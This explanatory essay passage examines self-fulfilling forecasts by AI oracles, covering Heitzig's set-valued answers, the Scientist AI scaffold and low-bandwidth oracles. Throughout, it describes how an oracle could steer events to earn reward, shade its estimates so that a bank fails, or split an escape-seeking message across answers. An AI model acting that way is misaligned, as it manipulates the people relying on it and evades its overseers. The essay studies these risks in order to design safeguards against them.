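Developers already train forecasting systems with the Brier score and reinforcement learning. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that searches for information about real events, gives a probability and is rewarded once the outcome is known. Its forecasts improved over consecutive days of training. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains a forecaster to maximise its total reward over a series of forecast dates, and identifies finding relevant information and turning it into accurate probabilities as two skills that can raise that reward. An oracle with a large audience could also raise its reward by changing the event.

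FutureWorld uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score better than the group's average. All of these answers are scored against the same outcome. Even if the system published one of them and drivers reacted, the comparison would still favour answers close to what happened, much as a stop-gradient does. The incentive to influence events would be stronger if developers published one answer per question and compared rewards across questions, because each answer would then be scored against an outcome it had helped to cause.

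Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that reinforcement learning may also change the steps a system takes before it answers. A web search is unlikely to change whether petrol stations run dry, but a system that could also post messages or trade could influence the outcome through those actions as well as through its published probability.

The direct evidence that trained forecasters steer events comes from small, artificial experiments. Hudson's networks learned to influence a simulated decision maker, but their training deliberately rewarded them for it. Armstrong and O'Rorke's network learned to ignore its own influence when it was scored only on answers that were kept hidden. Neither experiment shows what a large language model would learn from ordinary training on public forecasts.

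*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a different side effect in a large model that had to name an outcome and state its confidence in it. When trained only on the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy. According to the paper, correct guesses made with low confidence had earned too little reward to encourage the model to explore. The model was avoiding hard guesses rather than changing events, but its behaviour shows that a proper scoring rule can train unintended habits.

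Influence on real events would be harder to notice. Developers could test the petrol oracle by publishing 0.3 on some weekends and 0.5 on others, chosen at random. The chance of a shortage would be 35% after a forecast of 0.3 and 45% after a forecast of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 370 weekends with each number, or 14 years. They could complete the test in one weekend if the oracle made separate forecasts for 740 similar towns and drivers in one town didn't react to the forecasts for another.

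## Answering with a range, and fixed rules for choosing

An oracle with several self-consistent answers can determine what happens by choosing among them, and still be right every time. Heitzig, who objected that a hidden answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, accepts that answers change behaviour, because people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. But an oracle could learn to steer events through whatever method it uses to choose, so Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities, and that a rule written in advance determine which set.

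### Sets that stay correct

The reaction function f now has to cover sets. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The baseline is the event's chance if the oracle announces nothing. A set is strongly self-consistent if it contains exactly the chances that could result from announcing any part of it, including the empty part, which amounts to silence:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

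The answer is then correct for people whether they act on all of it, act on only some of it, or ignore it.

In the bank example, the chance of failure rises from 0.05 to 0.95 as the published probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose the depositors are nervous, so that the bank would fail with probability 0.6 if nobody published anything. The set must then contain 0.6. It must also contain 0.65, the chance of failure if depositors act on 0.6 alone. Acting on 0.65 gives 0.725, and so on up to 0.95. If the oracle may report only intervals, and depositors react to the midpoint, the smallest strongly self-consistent answer is "0.6 to 0.95". Publishing it makes the chance of failure about 0.91, which is inside the interval.

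One end of this interval is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the other is the answer that repeated correction would reach. Heitzig proves that this holds whenever two conditions are met. The reaction to single numbers must be continuous and must never fall as the number rises, and the reaction to an interval must stay within the range of reactions to the numbers in it. If the same bank had a baseline of 0.4, the answer would be "0.05 to 0.4". For rain, which forecasts don't affect, the set contains only the ordinary forecast.

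### Why a smallest set exists

A larger set has more parts. If F(C) stands for all the chances that could result from announcing parts of C, then F(C) can only grow when C grows. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, named after the Polish mathematicians Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski, needs nothing more than this. For sets of probabilities, the proof is short:

1. Call a set C sealed if F(C) lies inside C. The whole range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so at least one sealed set exists.
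2. Let L contain the numbers that belong to every sealed set. For any sealed set C, L lies inside C, so F(L) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since F(L) lies inside every sealed set, it lies inside L, and L is itself sealed.
3. Because F(L) lies inside L, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is sealed too. L lies inside every sealed set, so it lies inside F(L). The two sets are therefore equal.

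L is strongly self-consistent, and every other strongly self-consistent set contains it. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, the proof doesn't require continuity, so it still holds when the reaction has a jump. L contains the baseline, so it can't be empty.

To compute L, the oracle starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline and the second adds the reaction to it. A set of n numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, so the successive sets could have up to 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 members.

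The numbers may approach a limit that none of the steps includes, so Heitzig allows only sets that include their limits. Heitzig proves that the process then converges to the smallest such set if reactions are continuous, meaning that similar sets provoke similar reactions.

An oracle that reports intervals to two decimal places avoids the problem, because there are only 5,151 such intervals and its answer can grow at most 101 times before it stops, even if reactions jump. Rounding the ends outwards ensures that the reported interval is never narrower than the exact one.

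### The founder's question

Heitzig's worked example is a founder who asks whether her start-up will succeed. If the oracle announces a single probability p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

The self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. As with the bank, the middle one is unstable. Repeated corrections lead down to 0.1 if the announcement is slightly below 0.8, and up to 0.9 if it is slightly above. Without an announcement, the chance of success is 0.4.

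The founder reacts to the midpoint m of a range, but a wide range unsettles her and pulls the chance of success back towards 0.4. If the range has width w, the chance is (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The computation starts with a set containing only 0.40. Announcing 0.40 would lower the chance to 0.31, so 0.31 is added to the set. Announcing 0.31 alone would give 0.23, and announcing both numbers would give 0.27. Eventually the set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. Heitzig finds this fragmented answer awkward. An oracle limited to intervals would report "0.10 to 0.40" instead.

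Neither version includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the process starts below 0.8 and drifts down. Heitzig's alternative is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this is "0.10 to 0.90", which favors neither the pessimistic nor the optimistic answer but is much less informative.

| Answer published | Chance of success afterwards |
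|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

Heitzig leaves open which of the two rules is better. Neither lets the oracle choose, but whoever picks the rule nearly doubles or halves the founder's chances. The wide answer helps her, but it would hurt a bank with calm depositors and a baseline of 0.05. For that bank, the smallest answer is 0.05 and changes nothing. The alternative rule would announce "0.05 to 0.95", and depositors who react to the midpoint would then give the bank an even chance of failing.

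Reporting the range from the baseline to the nearest stable answer is a compromise that can fail, because acting on a number in the range can produce a chance outside it. Suppose the founder's baseline were 0.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1. The range would be "0.6 to 0.9", but acting on 0.6 would give a chance of 0.54.

### What the oracle can still influence

A fixed rule removes the choice among self-consistent answers, but the oracle still has to estimate how people would react. Near an unstable point, a small error in an estimate changes the whole answer. If the oracle estimates the bank's baseline as 0.49, the smallest interval is "0.05 to 0.49", and if it estimates 0.51, the smallest interval is "0.51 to 0.95". If depositors react to the midpoint, the bank fails with probability 0.16 after the first announcement and 0.84 after the second. An oracle that wanted the bank to fail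 would only need to raise its baseline estimate from 0.49 to 0.51.

As a safeguard, Heitzig proposes training the estimating model only on accuracy and using separate code to search for the set. No training signal may pass from the search back to the model. This removes a reward for shading the estimates, but they remain hard to check. The oracle announces only one set each time, so the outcome tests its estimate for that set and none of the thousands of others. Heitzig lists this as an open question.

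The method can also miss a good answer. Suppose the main road near the concert would jam with probability 0.9 if the app published nothing, and drivers react to the midpoint of a range. The smallest interval is then "0.45 to 0.9", although the single number 0.6 would be exactly right if the app published it.

### The contrarian gets the widest answer

Suppose the contrarian reacts to an interval's midpoint, making the event happen if the midpoint is below 0.5 and preventing it otherwise. Suppose also that the baseline is 0.5, so the interval starts as that single point. Acting on 0.5 prevents the event, so the interval must extend down to 0. Acting on the part from 0 to 0.4 makes the event certain, so the interval must also extend up to 1. The oracle therefore announces "0 to 1". The midpoint is 0.5, so the event doesn't happen. The answer is correct, but the same range would be correct for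 any event.

Heitzig regards an uninformative answer like this as a finding about the question. The smallest interval lies inside every other strongly self-consistent interval, so the oracle announces "0 to 1" only when no narrower interval is strongly self-consistent. The width also doesn't come from ordinary uncertainty, because the oracle answers exactly 0.5 for a fair coin. An oracle trained on the Brier score would announce 0.5 for both the coin and the contrarian, so readers can distinguish the two cases by the range but not by the single number.

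But strong self-consistency can be stricter than readers need. If the contrarian's threshold were 0.3, announcing "0 to 0.6" would prevent the event, and the true chance of 0 would be inside the interval. This answer fails Heitzig's definition because someone might act only on the part from 0 to 0.2, which would make the event certain. A program that always reads the whole answer would never act on just a part of it. The definition has to cover every part because the existence proof works only if F(C) grows with C.

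Restricting the answer to intervals also loses information. With a threshold of 0.5, the smallest set of any shape contains just 0, 0.5 and 1. This set shows that acting on any forecast settles the event, and that only silence leaves it uncertain. Neither the interval nor this set helps someone who has to prepare for the event. She would do better with a conditional forecast listing what the contrarian would do after each announcement, which the oracle has to work out anyway.

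### Choosing by written rules

Bengio and colleagues keep the single number and move the choice out of the trained model. In their design, the Scientist AI, a predictor estimates probabilities and a scaffold of ordinary code decides what to publish. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero, the organisation developing it, gives an example of the incentive the design is meant to remove. A footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup can predict accurately by forecasting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game.

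The effects of an answer must not influence the predictor's training even indirectly, so developers can't compare several trained versions by their accuracy after release and keep the best. The predictor still has to understand its own influence. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes training it on questions about how likely an event would be if it output q, for different values of q, including values it wouldn't actually give.

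Because q is given, the question has a definite answer even when no self-consistent prediction exists. The event is certain if the contrarian reads 0.3 and impossible if it reads 0.7. The predictor can report both facts without finding a fixed point.

The scaffold then looks for a number q such that the predictor, given that q will be published, returns q as its estimate. If several numbers meet this condition, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest criteria such as calibration on existing data, or a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. If no number meets the condition, the scaffold can publish one that nearly does.

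For the bank, the candidates are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, and a rule that prefers less harm selects 0.05. For the start-up, the same rule selects 0.9 if the designers count failure as a harm. For the contrarian, the closest number is 0.5, which misses by 0.5. Readers who saw only that number would take it for a forecast of even odds, so they would also need to see the size of the miss.

Before releasing any number, the scaffold has the predictor compare the risk of harm if the number is published with the risk if it isn't. The scaffold measures how much publication would raise the log-odds of harm, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the harm happens to the chance that it doesn't. Publishing 0.95 about the calm bank would raise the log-odds of failure by about 5.9, so the scaffold would block it under any cautious threshold. This check assumes that silence is safe, which would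 be wrong for a warning about a weak dam.

Heitzig objects that this design still relies on human judgement to choose among self-consistent answers, and proposes the smallest set as a criterion that requires no judgement. But someone still has to choose between Heitzig's two rules, and a rule that treats all outcomes alike gives no priority to the answer that saves the bank. An open choice seems better where nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm, but a range is more attractive where people disagree. In an election that a poll could tip either way, for example, any audited criterion for picking a forecast would favor one side.

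### What the Scientist AI has to assume

The scaffold's choices are only as good as the predictor's answers to questions about announcements that nobody has made. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem.

A second assumption is that a predictor won't seek influence if its training doesn't reward it. This matters even if the scaffold chooses well, because pushing the world towards predictability can be very dangerous even when it doesn't end in a self-consistent answer, as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns. Bengio and colleagues make the idea precise with a symmetry condition, which requires training to treat any two predictors the same if they differ only by swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand.

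They illustrate it with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the number while being perfectly accurate. To steer it towards 10, the predictor would forecast a 3/4 chance of moving up whenever the number is below 10. But a predictor that obeys the symmetry and forecasts a 3/4 chance of moving up from 3 must also forecast a 3/4 chance of moving down from −3, which leads away from 10.

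The condition does not protect against steering towards 0 from both sides, because that is itself symmetrical. It applies to the training process, because a trained predictor can break the symmetry by making uneven mistakes. Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders would find it hard to test for the property by observing a system's behaviour.

Their safety theorem caps the chance of getting a dangerous predictor at the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained predictors with similar training scores, and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either quantity directly, so the result depends on arguments that both are small.

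Those arguments work best for harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm occurs only if it misjudges 10,000 of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. A self-fulfilling forecast may need far less coordination, because one large error about the effect of publishing 0.95 could be enough to start a bank run.

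Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose the scaffold blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of a bank's failure by 0.4 or more, and it releases ten answers that each raise them by 0.3. If the effects add up, the ten answers together raise the chance of failure from 5% to 51%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget for all releases, but leave the details to future work.

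### A short list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a simpler restriction alongside their counterfactual oracle. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". A message that could persuade people to set the oracle free would probably need many words, so a short list can exclude it even if nobody knows its wording.

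The list does not stop self-fulfilling answers. If depositors trust the oracle and it answers "yes" when asked whether their bank will fail, that answer may be enough to make it fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same after it is published.

Suppose the oracle has to name which of three companies' shares will gain most in a week. Its reward is 1 if its choice comes first, 0.5 if second and 0 if last. Without an announcement, the shares would gain 4%, 3% and 1%. If being named adds half a percentage point, only the first company can win, so the question is a good one. If it adds two points, naming the second company lifts its gain to 5%, ahead of the first company's 4%. The oracle then earns the full reward for naming either of these two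 companies and can choose between them for any reason, a freedom Heitzig wants to remove.

Some answers can be scored only by comparison with an alternative. If an oracle recommends a research project and the users fund only that one, they can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one.

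Answers that are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. But if they can't check the first half before reading the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a message that gets both of them released. The designers therefore have to check and reward each answer before they ask for the next. If a single oracle answers a series of questions, each reward must likewise depend only on the current answer, or the oracle could spread such a message over several answers.
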